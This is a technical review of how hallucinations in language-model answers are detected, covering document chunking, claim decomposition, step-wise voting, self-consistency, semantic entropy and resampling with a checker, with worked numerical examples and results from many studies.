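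This suggests that scattered evidence is the bigger problem for documents of moderate length, but we can infer little from it about very long ones. Four of the 12 datasets come from RAGTruth, whose longest document has 2,632 tokens by Liu and colleagues' count, which is only about four chunks. None of these studies measured how the false accept rate grows from 4 chunks to 50.

Taking the maximum also means that one anomalous score can determine the verdict. Laban and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by sorting all of a summary sentence's scores into 50 bins and training a small layer to turn the counts into one score. The result then depends less on any single chunk, but the layer needs training data.

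### Subtracting the best contradiction

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, a system from August 2026 that looks for evidence both for and against a claim. HallDetect takes the whole document as one chunk, then splits the document into 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks, for a total of at most 31 regardless of the document's length. Small chunks make a single wrong figure easier to notice, and large ones can hold evidence from distant passages.

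For each chunk k, an encoder with 435 million parameters estimates the probability that the chunk entails the claim, P(E), and the probability that it contradicts the claim, P(C). The score is

score(c) = max P(E | k, c) − max P(C | k, c)

where each maximum is over all the chunks, so the best support and the best contradiction can come from different places. Suppose that the encoder misreads a passage about an older repair programme and gives "Repairs cost $6.3 million" a support score of 0.70. The ordinary maximum would accept the claim. If the chunk with page 31, which puts the cost at $3.6 million, contradicts it with a probability of 0.95, HallDetect's score is −0.25. A claim that the document never mentions should have low values for both and a score near zero. HallDetect combines the scores of an answer's claims with a geometric mean, and flags the whole answer if any claim scores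 zero or less.

Subtraction corrects a false accept only if some passage contradicts the claim. It also gives every good claim up to 31 chances to be wrongly judged contradicted. On a set of news summaries, HallDetect caught 96% to 100% of the bad ones, depending on which model split the summaries into claims, but only 58% to 64% of its flags were correct. In the version of this dataset that Sankararaman and colleagues used, 52% of the summaries were bad. If the proportion was the same here, flagging every summary would have done almost as well, and HallDetect rejected more than half of the good summaries.

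Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, found a similar pattern in a system where a contradiction in any one chunk outweighs support in the others during the first round of checking. With chunks of 15 sentences, the share of flags that were correct fell from 68% to 64% when they increased the overlap between neighbouring chunks from 5 sentences to 10, which makes more chunks. More overlap should make split evidence rarer, so the likelier cause is additional false contradictions. With chunks of 25 or 35 sentences, the share was about 77% and the overlap hardly mattered.

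HallDetect's chunks overlap even more, because every sentence appears in five of them. Its errors are therefore far from independent, and the 27% figure would overstate its risk of false accepts. Its chunks also grow with the document, which is a bigger concern. The news articles had 700 to 800 words, so the smallest chunks had about 50. For the utility's review, the smallest chunks would have about 2,000 tokens, and one wrong digit is harder to notice in that much text. Oukelmoun and colleagues didn't test chunking separately from splitting the answer into claims, so their results don't show how much the five sizes contribute.

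### Retrieving a few passages first

A system can rank the chunks by relevance and check only the top few, which saves computation and leaves fewer chances for a false accept. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a system that checks each claim against the five most relevant 15-sentence chunks. A small entailment model can accept a claim by itself only if it scores the claim above 0.99, and a larger model decides the rest. Sankararaman and colleagues rank passages by relevance to the user's question and keep enough to cover 90% of the total relevance, usually three or four passages.

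Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Context*, retrieve a separate set of short passages for each claim, few enough to fit into a 512-token checker. The method as they describe it had an F1 of 0.72 on RAGTruth. The company's own version, with a proprietary entailment model and other undisclosed improvements, reached 0.83. Like Yang and Huang's system, it was weakest on structured records. Gerner and colleagues warn that retrieving so few passages raises the risk of missing the right one. Without that passage, even a perfect checker will reject a claim that the full context supports.

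A similarity search through a long paper can miss the evidence. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) presents a tool that checks whether the papers cited in a scientific manuscript support its claims about them. The tool split each cited paper into overlapping windows of three to five sentences and ranked them by similarity to the claim. The top three windows included the annotated evidence for only 52% of claims, a share that rose to 69% when a second model re-ranked the best candidates. For claims about abstracts, which are much shorter, the similarity ranking alone found the evidence 94% of the time.

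Several language models then judged the same 100 claims twice, first with the correct passages and then with the three the search had found.

| Model | Accuracy with the correct passages | Accuracy with the top three found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, high reasoning effort | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 52% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (550B) | 64% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, medium reasoning effort | 73% | 64% |

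With only 100 claims, each figure could easily be off by nine or ten points, but accuracy fell in all seven configurations tested, by 5 to 17 points. GPT-5.6 Terra with searched passages did about as well as the much weaker GPT-5.4 nano with the correct ones, so improving the search may help as much as using a better checker. These are general-purpose models, and a small specialised checker could lose more or less accuracy.

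### Do long-context models make chunking unnecessary?

Liu and colleagues extended an encoder's input limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens and tested it as a checker on 337 answers about documents that averaged 17,500 tokens. A language model had inserted errors into half of the answers. The extended encoder found 55% of the errors, compared with 6% for an 8,000-token checker, and took 63 milliseconds to process a 24,000-token input.

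The comparison doesn't settle whether chunking is necessary, because the 8,000-token checker cut off the part of the document that didn't fit. A fair test would give that checker the whole document in chunks. It also flagged too few claims, which is strange because a checker that can't see the evidence should flag too many. This may be because the cut also removed part of the answer, which comes last in the input.

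Fitting a document into the input doesn't guarantee that a model can connect its parts. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues had their encoder predict a hidden word from a passage elsewhere in the same text. The encoder did this reliably when the passage was up to about 2,000 tokens away but struggled from about 4,000, which is about five pages of the utility's review. The long-input checker also had an F1 of only 0.50 on the long documents, and it scored slightly lower than the larger version of LettuceDetect on RAGTruth's short ones (77.0 against 79.2).

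Large models can take much longer inputs, but they don't always find the evidence either. When Mocan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra read each cited paper in full and pick out the relevant passages, it found the annotated evidence for 68% of the claims. Their search with re-ranking found it for 69%. Reading the full paper was simpler, and they made it the default.

Yu and colleagues combine both approaches. Their system first checks each claim against chunks of 25 sentences, then has a model check it again against the whole context. In one of their examples, the claim is that verified new users can extend a free trial once by seven days. The evidence is in three sentences, and no chunk contains all of them, so the claim fails the first check but passes when the model reads the whole context.

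With GPT-4o mini as the checker, the second round raised the share of bad answers caught from 66% to 72% on a set of 408 answers, with almost no change in the share of flags that were correct. On a larger set of 2,675 answers, the second round caught more bad answers but raised more false alarms, and F1 stayed at 0.845. When the same model looked for errors in a single pass over the whole context, its F1 on the smaller set was 0.727, compared with 0.740 for checking chunks alone and 0.776 for both rounds. The single pass also didn't split the answer into claims, so chunking may not explain all of the difference.

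On current evidence, a long input is most useful for rechecking claims that no single chunk supports. Documents with more than 100,000 tokens would still need to be split or searched before even a checker that accepts 32,000 tokens could handle them.

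## Does breaking an answer or a task into small pieces help?

Suppose the model writes this about the water utility: "After the regulator fined it in May, the utility replaced most of its cast-iron mains, which had caused the leaks." Decomposition turns this sentence into claims that a checker can judge one at a time:

1. The regulator fined the water utility in May.
2. The water utility replaced most of its cast-iron mains.
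3. The utility replaced the mains after the regulator fined it.
4. The utility's cast-iron mains had caused the leaks.

If the review dates the replacement to April, only claim 3 fails. The airline summary from *MiniCheck* also splits into four facts, and only the one about the experts and the weather is wrong.

A careless split changes the meaning. "It replaced its cast-iron mains" leaves "it" undefined and drops the word "most". If the utility replaced 70% of the mains, a good checker should reject this claim even though the original sentence was right. Leaving out claim 3 hides the error in the order of events, because the other three claims pass. Decontextualisation, which rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, fixes the pronoun. But if the rewriting model replaces "it" with "the regulator", it creates a new error.

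Sewon Min and colleagues popularised this kind of splitting in 2023 with FActScore, which breaks model-written biographies into single facts, checks each one against Wikipedia and reports the share that pass. Researchers still don't agree on how large a claim should be. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, require each claim to state one indivisible fact, keep enough information to match the original, be worth verifying, and make sense without the surrounding text. Using this definition, their annotators found 4,956 claims in 500 answers, about ten per answer.

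Splitters often divide the same text into different numbers of claims. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators differed on 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more claims in 48 of those cases. The prompt can make a bigger difference. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 22.9 claims per text with FActScore's prompt and 8.3 with the prompt from VeriScore, a later variant that tries to keep only verifiable claims. Some of FActScore's extra claims are useless, such as one stating that 12 February 2025 is a date.

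Hu, Long and Wang (2024) looked at cases in *Decomposition Dilemmas* where a checker judged the whole text correctly but got it wrong after the text was split. The splits left out context or a logical link, used vague references, produced too many trivial claims, or changed the meaning. For example, one answer says that the success of the Su-57, a Russian fighter jet, will depend on several factors. FActScore turns part of this into a claim that begins "Another factor is its ability", without naming the jet or mentioning its success. VeriScore drops the statement.

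### Accuracy with and without splitting

*MiniCheck* compared checking claims whole with splitting them into separate facts on LLM-AggreFact, accepting a split claim only if the document supported every fact. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points, to 75.6%, and lowered that of the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck model by 1.4 points, to 73.3%. The changes for four older checkers ranged from −3.3 to +1.2 points. A claim typically contained two to four facts, so splitting required two to four times as much computation. The MiniCheck model may have had less to gain than most, because it had already been trained to look for evidence for every fact in a claim.

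Hu and colleagues ran a similar comparison, but after splitting, they searched for new evidence for each claim. The table shows balanced accuracy on WiCE's Wikipedia sentences and on FELM, a set of short ChatGPT answers to general-knowledge questions.

| Text | Checker | Not split | VeriScore's splits | FActScore's splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck (7B) | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
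| FELM | MiniCheck (7B) | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| FELM | GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and harm strong ones. These figures support that only loosely, because AlignScore's best result on WiCE is still close to guessing, and GPT-4o mini, the strongest checker on FELM, gained as much from VeriScore's splits as MiniCheck did. The number of claims seems to matter more than the checker's strength. On FELM, VeriScore produced about five claims per answer and FActScore nearly nine.

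Bad splits also caused much of the damage. On the FELM dataset, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0% when Hu and colleagues had a model criticise and redo the splits made by FActScore. Doing the same on a set of political claims added only half a percentage point.

The best size for a claim also seems to depend on the checker. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) merged single facts from FActScore's biographies in pairs to make claims with 2, 4, 8 and 16 facts. They measured a checker's confidence as |P(true) − P(false)|, the gap between the probabilities it gave to the two verdicts. When both were given retrieved evidence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was most confident about single facts, while a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the task was most confident about claims with four facts. Confidence correlated closely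 with accuracy (r = 0.88).

Lu and colleagues then trained a small program to decide whether to split each claim again, rewarding it when the checker became more confident. For claims from PerplexityAI with two or four facts, this improved accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points over other ways of splitting. It did much worse on ChatGPT's claims. With retrieved evidence, the checker became more confident about four-fact claims, but its accuracy was only 65%, compared with 81% to 89% for the other splitters. That comparison is hard to interpret because six of the other splitters' twelve results on four-fact ChatGPT claims are exactly 83.5%, which suggests that the system gave every claim the same verdict in those cases.

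Magomere and colleagues tried to train a splitter that helps the checker reach accurate verdicts and preserves the meaning of the original text. Their 8-billion-parameter model works through each sentence in four steps. It finds the verifiable part, rewrites it to stand alone, lists relationships such as cause and time, and then writes the claims. They first trained it on examples written by a 405-billion-parameter model, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct output format, for accurate verdicts from the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, and for passing a quality checklist.

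Averaged over six test settings, MiniCheck's macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the two verdicts) was 71.8 with the trained splitter, 69.8 with VeriScore's prompt and 65.5 with FActScore's. The choice of splitter clearly affects the score, but the main comparison did not include unsplit text. On FELM, where Hu and colleagues had tested the same checker in a similar setup, balanced accuracy was 56.8% without splitting and 56.4% with the trained splitter.

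Splitting may be more useful for long answers. Magomere and colleagues also tested Lu and colleagues' method, which left most texts nearly whole, with 1.7 claims on average. With this method, the checker accepted 94% of the good long answers from Bing Chat but caught only 8% of the bad ones. Magomere and colleagues' own splitter made about 31 claims per answer, and with it the checker accepted 61% of the good answers and caught 50% of the bad, a balanced accuracy of still only about 56%. A bad answer usually contains many correct statements, and a checker that reads everything at once can miss a single error among them.

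### Matched evidence and reliable verdicts

Splitting should be most useful when it helps the checker find evidence. If the checker reads the utility's review one chunk at a time, no single chunk supports the whole sentence "Leaks took 14% of the supply and repairs cost $3.6 million", because the figures are on pages 9 and 31. After splitting, the checker can match each half to the page with its figure. *MiniCheck*'s test couldn't show this benefit, because it compared whole and split claims against the same document. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of claims about numbers, found that splitting helped most with claims that were partly right and partly wrong, and attributed this to better retrieval of evidence.

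In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) proposed that splitting a claim helps only if each piece has its own evidence and the verdicts on the pieces are reliable. To test this, they split 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into 1,169 pieces and had annotators label each piece and mark the sentences in news articles that were relevant to it. Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false.

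| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Rumour with all its evidence, not split | 56.4 |
| Pieces, all the evidence repeated for each, no verdicts | 58.1 |
| Pieces, all the evidence repeated for each, correct verdicts | 58.7 |
| Pieces, matched evidence, no verdicts | 54.9 |
| Pieces, matched evidence, correct verdicts | 62.7 |
| Pieces, matched evidence, Qwen3-14B's verdicts | 59.6 |
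| Pieces, all the evidence repeated for each, Qwen3-14B's verdicts | 43.4 |

The results largely fit the hypothesis. Only matched evidence with correct verdicts clearly improved performance, by about six points. Matched evidence alone did slightly worse than not splitting, perhaps because the short extracts left out context the model needed to combine them. The model's own, less reliable verdicts did a lot of harm when it had all the evidence for every piece, but much less when the evidence was matched.

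The six-point gain is close to the most this setup could produce, because people chose the evidence and supplied the verdicts. With the model's verdicts, the matched version still scored three points above the unsplit one, but its score varied by about as much between runs. Akhter and colleagues also tested two other datasets without verdicts or matched evidence, which nobody had marked for those datasets. Splitting lowered macro-F1 from 75.5 to 68.8 on one and made no clear difference on the other.

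They also argue that a cautious checker, which often answers "unverified", does less harm than one that commits to wrong verdicts, but their results give this little support. With matched evidence, verdicts from the more cautious of their two models led to a macro-F1 of 58.4, slightly below the 59.6 with Qwen3-14B's verdicts, and the score varied by 12 points between runs.

### Reading each sentence with those before it

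Rewriting claims to stand alone takes extra computation and doesn't always make the verdict more accurate. *MiniCheck*'s developers had GPT-4 rewrite claims from seven datasets, which changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in each. GPT-4's balanced accuracy as a checker stayed the same, and that of the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck fell by 0.6 points. A checker that has the document may often be able to guess what a pronoun refers to. The developers still expect rewriting to help with retrieval, where a search for "its cost" across thousands of documents could bring up the wrong one.

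*ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids rewriting by giving the checker the earlier sentences of the answer. In the paper's example, an answer introduces two phones, the Stellar Pro and the Orbit Lite, and recommends "the former" for photography. The next sentence is "Its body is made of titanium." The product sheet lists a titanium body for the Pro and an aluminium one for the Lite, so the verdict depends on which phone "its" refers to. The checker reads the product sheet and all three sentences, then labels the third as supported, unsupported or contradicted.

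Yin and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to do this. On 14 standard datasets, the better of its two versions averaged a macro-F1 of 73.5, compared with 72.8 for the best existing checker of similar size. The model's lead was much larger on sentences that depend on earlier ones. The version that gives only a verdict scored 91.4 on summaries of broadcast interviews and 92.2 on summaries of city council meetings, while the next-best small checker scored about 80 on each.

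Language models labelled those two test sets. The developers made 6,000 of the 96,000 training examples in much the same way, from the same two collections of interviews and meetings. On a third set, with human labels, the lead was only four points (83.6 against 79.5). The earlier sentences explain only part of the improvement. When Yin and colleagues removed them during both training and testing, the model still scored 88.6 on the council meetings. Familiarity with this kind of text may explain some of the remaining lead.

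Still, the method adds little computation. It needs one model call per sentence, while rewriting with a language model requires a second call. It checked 623 sentences in 317 seconds, slightly less than the 340 seconds taken by a small pronoun-resolving program followed by another 8-billion-parameter checker.

### How false alarms add up

If a checker accepts each correct claim with probability a, and its errors are independent, it accepts all n claims in a fully correct answer with probability aⁿ. For a = 95% and n = 30, this is 21%, so the checker wrongly rejects at least one claim in 79% of fully correct answers. To pass 90% of fully correct 30-claim answers, it would have to accept 99.65% of correct claims.

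Suppose that the same checker accepts 20% of bad claims. Its balanced accuracy on single claims is then 87.5%. If the system rejects an answer whenever any claim fails, it accepts an answer with 29 good claims and one bad one with probability 0.20 × 0.95²⁹, or about 4.5%. But it also rejects about 79% of answers with 30 good claims, so its balanced accuracy on whole answers is only 58%. This may partly explain why even good checkers do little better than guessing on long answers.

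In reality the errors will cluster in certain answers. A checker that handles paraphrase poorly will raise several false alarms on one answer and none on another, so more than 21% of the correct answers would probably pass. The figure depends on how strongly the errors cluster, which none of these studies measured.

Averaging the scores reduces the false alarms but can hide real errors. Hu and colleagues use a harmonic mean, as do Magomere and colleagues for whole answers, and both accept the text if the result is above 0.5. If each good claim scores 0.97 and one bad claim scores 0.04, an answer with eight claims in total has a harmonic mean of 0.25 and fails, but an answer with 30 claims has a harmonic mean of 0.55 and passes with the same error. For long answers, it is therefore better to report a verdict on each claim than a single combined verdict.

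### Splitting a task and voting at each step

A task with many steps has a similar problem, because one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. If a model gets each step right with probability p and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets all s steps right is pˢ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it gets all the steps right about 37% of the time in a 1,000-step task and practically never in a million-step task.

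In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) reduced the error rate by checking each step before starting the next. They tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, just over a million. In earlier tests, leading models had usually succeeded with five or six disks but failed with more.

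The system, called MAKER, makes one move at a time:

1. A model call receives the current state of the puzzle and returns the next move and the state that follows.
2. The system discards the response if it has warning signs, such as a formatting error, instead of trying to repair it. A badly formatted response may also contain bad reasoning.
3. Fresh calls answer the same step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
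4. The system accepts that answer and passes the new state to the next step.

In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same alternative. The right answer then wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The table applies this formula to a model that gets each step right 99% of the time.

| Votes ahead (k) | Wrong result per step | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps | Chance of finishing 1,000,000 steps |
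|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 90% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 99.9% | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99.999% | 99% |

Requiring one more vote makes an error about 99 times rarer but adds only about one call per step. With k = 4, the system needs about four calls per step on average. MAKER completed the full task without error, using relatively small models that don't reason at length before answering.

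The method relies on separable steps. A Hanoi move depends only on where the disks are now, so each call can be short and doesn't need the history. If a model with 99% accuracy per move had to produce 100 moves in a single call, it would get them all right only 37% of the time, and there would be far more possible wrong answers. Votes would also be harder to count for tasks with free-text answers, because MAKER requires exact matches. Meyerson and colleagues specified the steps in advance, and they acknowledge that finding a good way to split a task automatically is an open problem. The result is good evidence that the error correction works, but weaker evidence about tasks whose steps nobody knows beforehand, since a short program can solve the puzzle without a language model.

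The second condition is that the right answer must be more likely than any particular wrong one at every step. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time on one unusual step and makes the same mistake the other 60%. Voting with k = 4 lowers its chance of getting that step right from 40% to 16%. Even one such step in a million would probably ruin the run. Kelly and colleagues found that models get some questions wrong on every try, even easy ones, so errors shared across samples are not rare. Discarding suspicious responses helps only if these errors come with a visible warning sign.

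The utility's "20% more" claim does split well. A small checker can check each year's repair cost against the review, and a calculator can do the division, so there is no need to sample the arithmetic several times and take a vote.

### Checking the main claims in a solution

Most reasoning doesn't divide into a million identical steps, but a checker can still examine its most important claims. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this for contest mathematics in *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning*. A model writes many solutions to a problem and, with each one, lists five intermediate claims that the answer depends on. In a separate call, the same model sees the problem and the five claims, but not the original reasoning or final answer, and tries to refute each claim.

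Each solution gets a weight of f⁵, where f is the fraction of its five claims that the check does not refute. The weight is 1 with no refuted claims, 0.33 with one and 0.08 with two. The method adds up the weights of the solutions that reach each final answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. Suppose five solutions agree on a wrong answer and three on the right one. A majority vote picks the wrong answer. If the check refutes one claim in each wrong solution and none in the others, the wrong answer totals 1.64 and the right answer totals 3, so the method chooses the right answer.

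Xu and colleagues tested four models on four sets of contest problems. One method used 32 solutions and 32 checks, and the other took a majority vote over 64 solutions, so both made 64 calls. Checking was more accurate in 14 of the 16 comparisons, equal in one and slightly worse in one. Gemma-4-12B gained the most, rising from 76.7% to 88.8% on one contest, but generated 33% more text. On another contest, GPT-OSS-20B rose from 77.5% to 82.2% and generated 37% less. Each contest has only a few dozen problems, so individual gains are uncertain, but the overall pattern is convincing.

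The gain came from checking the claims, not from asking the model to list them. Listing claims made GPT-OSS-20B's individual solutions 0.7 to 4.6 points less accurate. Weighting the same solutions by the check results then raised accuracy 4.5 to 7 points above that of an unweighted vote. With one claim per solution instead of five, accuracy was 2.7 to 7.1 points lower, but that comparison also changed how steeply the weights fell, so it doesn't isolate the value of having more claims. The main comparison was with majority voting, and a checker that read each whole solution might have done as well.

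The checks only reweight answers the model has already produced, so they can't supply a right answer that is missing from the sample. When the majority answer was wrong but at least one GPT-OSS-20B solution had the right answer, the method recovered it about 37% of the time.

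## How much does drawing more answers help?

Every extra answer raises coverage, the probability that at least one sampled answer is correct. But a system usually has to submit a single answer, so it also needs a way to pick a correct one. The simplest way uses no checker and relies on how well the answers agree.

### Majority voting

Majority voting, which many papers call self-consistency, has three steps:

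1. The model answers the same question many times. It picks each token partly at random, so its reasoning differs from one response to the next.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and ignores the reasoning.
3. The system submits the most common final answer.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, found that voting over 40 responses per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A much weaker model with 20 billion parameters improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. They also tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability the model had assigned to the response. PaLM-540B then scored 74.1%, no better than with a plain count, because the weights were nearly equal.

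Voting assumes that correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, a large vote will almost always be right. But as with MAKER's votes on single steps, a wrong answer that is more common than the right one will usually win, and a single try would then be more likely to be right.

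When weak models face hard questions, voting often lowers expected accuracy on individual questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 answers from each of two small models to each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single answer, voting lowered expected accuracy on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose a little, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because the gains were rarer but larger. Even on the questions where Qwen's answers agreed most, the winning answer was correct only 52.5% of the time.

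Agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the answers are not independent. To save computation, a system can stop a model's reasoning early once its provisional answer has stayed the same for a while. But *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that these successive answers share most of their reasoning, so one early mistake affects all of them.

The final answers must also be easy to compare. Two programs that do the same job rarely have identical text, but one can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. This requires test inputs but not the correct outputs. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) note this advantage over filtering with ordinary tests.

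### Measuring agreement between free-text answers

A model rarely phrases a longer answer the same way twice, so measuring agreement requires a judgement about meaning. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used an entailment model for this:

1. The generator writes the response that needs checking.
2. It writes N more responses to the same request, with more randomness. The researchers used N = 20.
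3. For each sentence r of the first response and each extra response Sₙ, the entailment model estimates the probability that Sₙ contradicts r.
4. The average of these probabilities is the sentence's score:

score(r) = (1/N) × [P(S₁ contradicts r) + … + P(S_N contradicts r)]

This method checks each sentence against the extra responses, as an ordinary checker would check it against a source document. Scores range from near 0 for a sentence that agrees with all of them to near 1 for an invented detail that changes every time. Another version asks a large language model whether each extra response supports the sentence and uses the share of "no" answers as the score.

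Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators found at least one error in 73% of the sentences. The prompted version's passage scores correlated at 0.78 with the human scores, compared with 0.74 for the entailment version and 0.57 for the average probability GPT-3 gave its own words. When they replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation rose to 0.86, so it is still better to check against a source text when there is one.

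The prompted version takes a lot of compute. A typical eight-sentence passage needs 20 extra passages and 160 judgements. Most of that compute adds very little, since using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation only from 0.78 to 0.76.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, instead measured how widely the answers to one question spread across different meanings. They drew ten answers and put two answers in the same group if each entailed the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If P(m) is the share of answers in group m, the semantic entropy is

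H = −Σ P(m) log P(m)

where the sum runs over all groups. If all ten answers have the same meaning, H is 0. If eight answers put the water utility's repair costs at $3.6 million and two put them at $6.3 million, H is 0.5. Ten different meanings give 2.3, the highest possible value. Another version of the measure uses the model's own probabilities for the answers instead of counting them.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers. The grouping can be too strict. In one case, some sampled answers gave a television service's launch date as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

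Longer texts need an extra step because a model that writes a biography twice may discuss the person's family in one version and career in the other. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the text into claims, had a model write, for each claim, questions that the claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question.

### Errors that recur in every sample

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, a vote selects it, SelfCheckGPT finds no contradiction and semantic entropy is zero. A correct answer given every time produces the same results, so no measure based only on agreement can distinguish the two. Farquhar and colleagues state this limit and aim only to detect errors that vary from one sample to the next. Kelly and colleagues found that errors that repeat in every sample are still common in the best models.

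*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Tan and colleagues drew 15 answers per question and separated errors that were the same in every sample from errors that varied. Semantic entropy detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.88 but the constant ones with only 0.46. The second figure is below 0.5 probably because correct answers sometimes vary a little, which makes them look more suspicious than errors that never vary.

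Letting a model reason before it answers makes its remaining errors more alike. Althoubi drew eight answers per question from two sizes of the Qwen3 model, which can answer with or without a reasoning stage using the same weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model reasoned first. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the probability of a match rose from 38% to 51%.

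That makes errors harder to outvote, but models also make fewer of them when they reason. With reasoning, the share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500 the two effects roughly cancelled out, and a vote over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning. The reasoning models were already about 95% accurate, so they gained only 1.1 percentage points.

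Changing the wording around a question may expose some errors that simple repetition misses. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, add a sentence that is on topic but doesn't help with the answer. Before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, for example, they state that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They draw 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and calculate

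C3 = 1 − (distance between the two sets of answers)

where the distance ranges from 0 to 1. A low score means that an irrelevant sentence was enough to change the model's answers.

Averaged over 16 models, C3 beat plain agreement on all six benchmarks, though often by little. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its AUROC was 0.823, against 0.792 for agreement. Its score was a much better estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, differing from actual accuracy by an average of 0.166 instead of 0.393. However, drawing 60 answers to check one takes a lot of computation, and some errors persist when the wording changes. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of high-school statistics questions to which models gave consistent but wrong answers. On that benchmark the AUROC was only 0.597. In principle, a model that guesses at random in the same way under both conditions would also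 get a high score.

Varying the prompts may not improve a majority vote much either. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites an argument that varied prompts don't raise the highest accuracy the vote can reach, because the errors remain just as correlated.

Catching a constant error requires information from outside the samples, such as a source text, a test or a different model. A checker with that information can overrule the majority, but it will sometimes overrule a correct one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) distinguishes "rescues", which replace a wrong answer with a right one, from "regressions", which do the reverse. The change in accuracy shows only the difference between the two. When the researchers let the results of executed programs overrule the vote, settings with similar gains in accuracy had different numbers of regressions.

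### Resampling with a checker

With a checker that accepts or rejects each answer, the system can keep drawing until one passes. Let p be the probability that a single answer is correct, t the checker's true accept rate and f its false accept rate. Then for each draw:

- a = tp is the probability that the answer is correct and the checker accepts it.
- s = tp + f(1 − p) is the probability that the checker accepts the answer, correct or not.

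Suppose that the system draws up to N answers and submits the first one that the checker accepts, or nothing if it rejects them all. To submit a correct answer on draw k, the checker must reject the first k − 1 answers and then accept a correct one. If the draws are independent, this has probability (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹a. Adding up the cases from k = 1 to N gives the probability S of submitting a correct answer:

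S = a[1 + (1 − s) + … + (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹] = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same formula for a system that draws all N answers and then submits a random one of those accepted. The first factor, a/s, is the checker's precision, meaning the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the probability that the checker accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as N grows. Drawing more answers therefore moves the probability of submitting a correct answer closer to a/s, but cannot raise it above a/s.

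The table shows the results for p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, which give a = 0.27, s = 0.41 and a ceiling of 66%.

| Samples (N) | Submits a correct answer | Submits a wrong answer | Submits nothing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 14% | 59% | 30% |
| 2 | 43% | 22% | 35% | 51% |
| 4 | 58% | 30% | 12% | 76% |
| 8 | 65% | 34% | 1% | 94% |
| 16 | 66% | 34% | 0% | 99.7% |

A set of 16 answers almost certainly contains a correct one, but the system still submits a wrong answer about a third of the time. Nearly all of the benefit of drawing more answers comes from the first eight.

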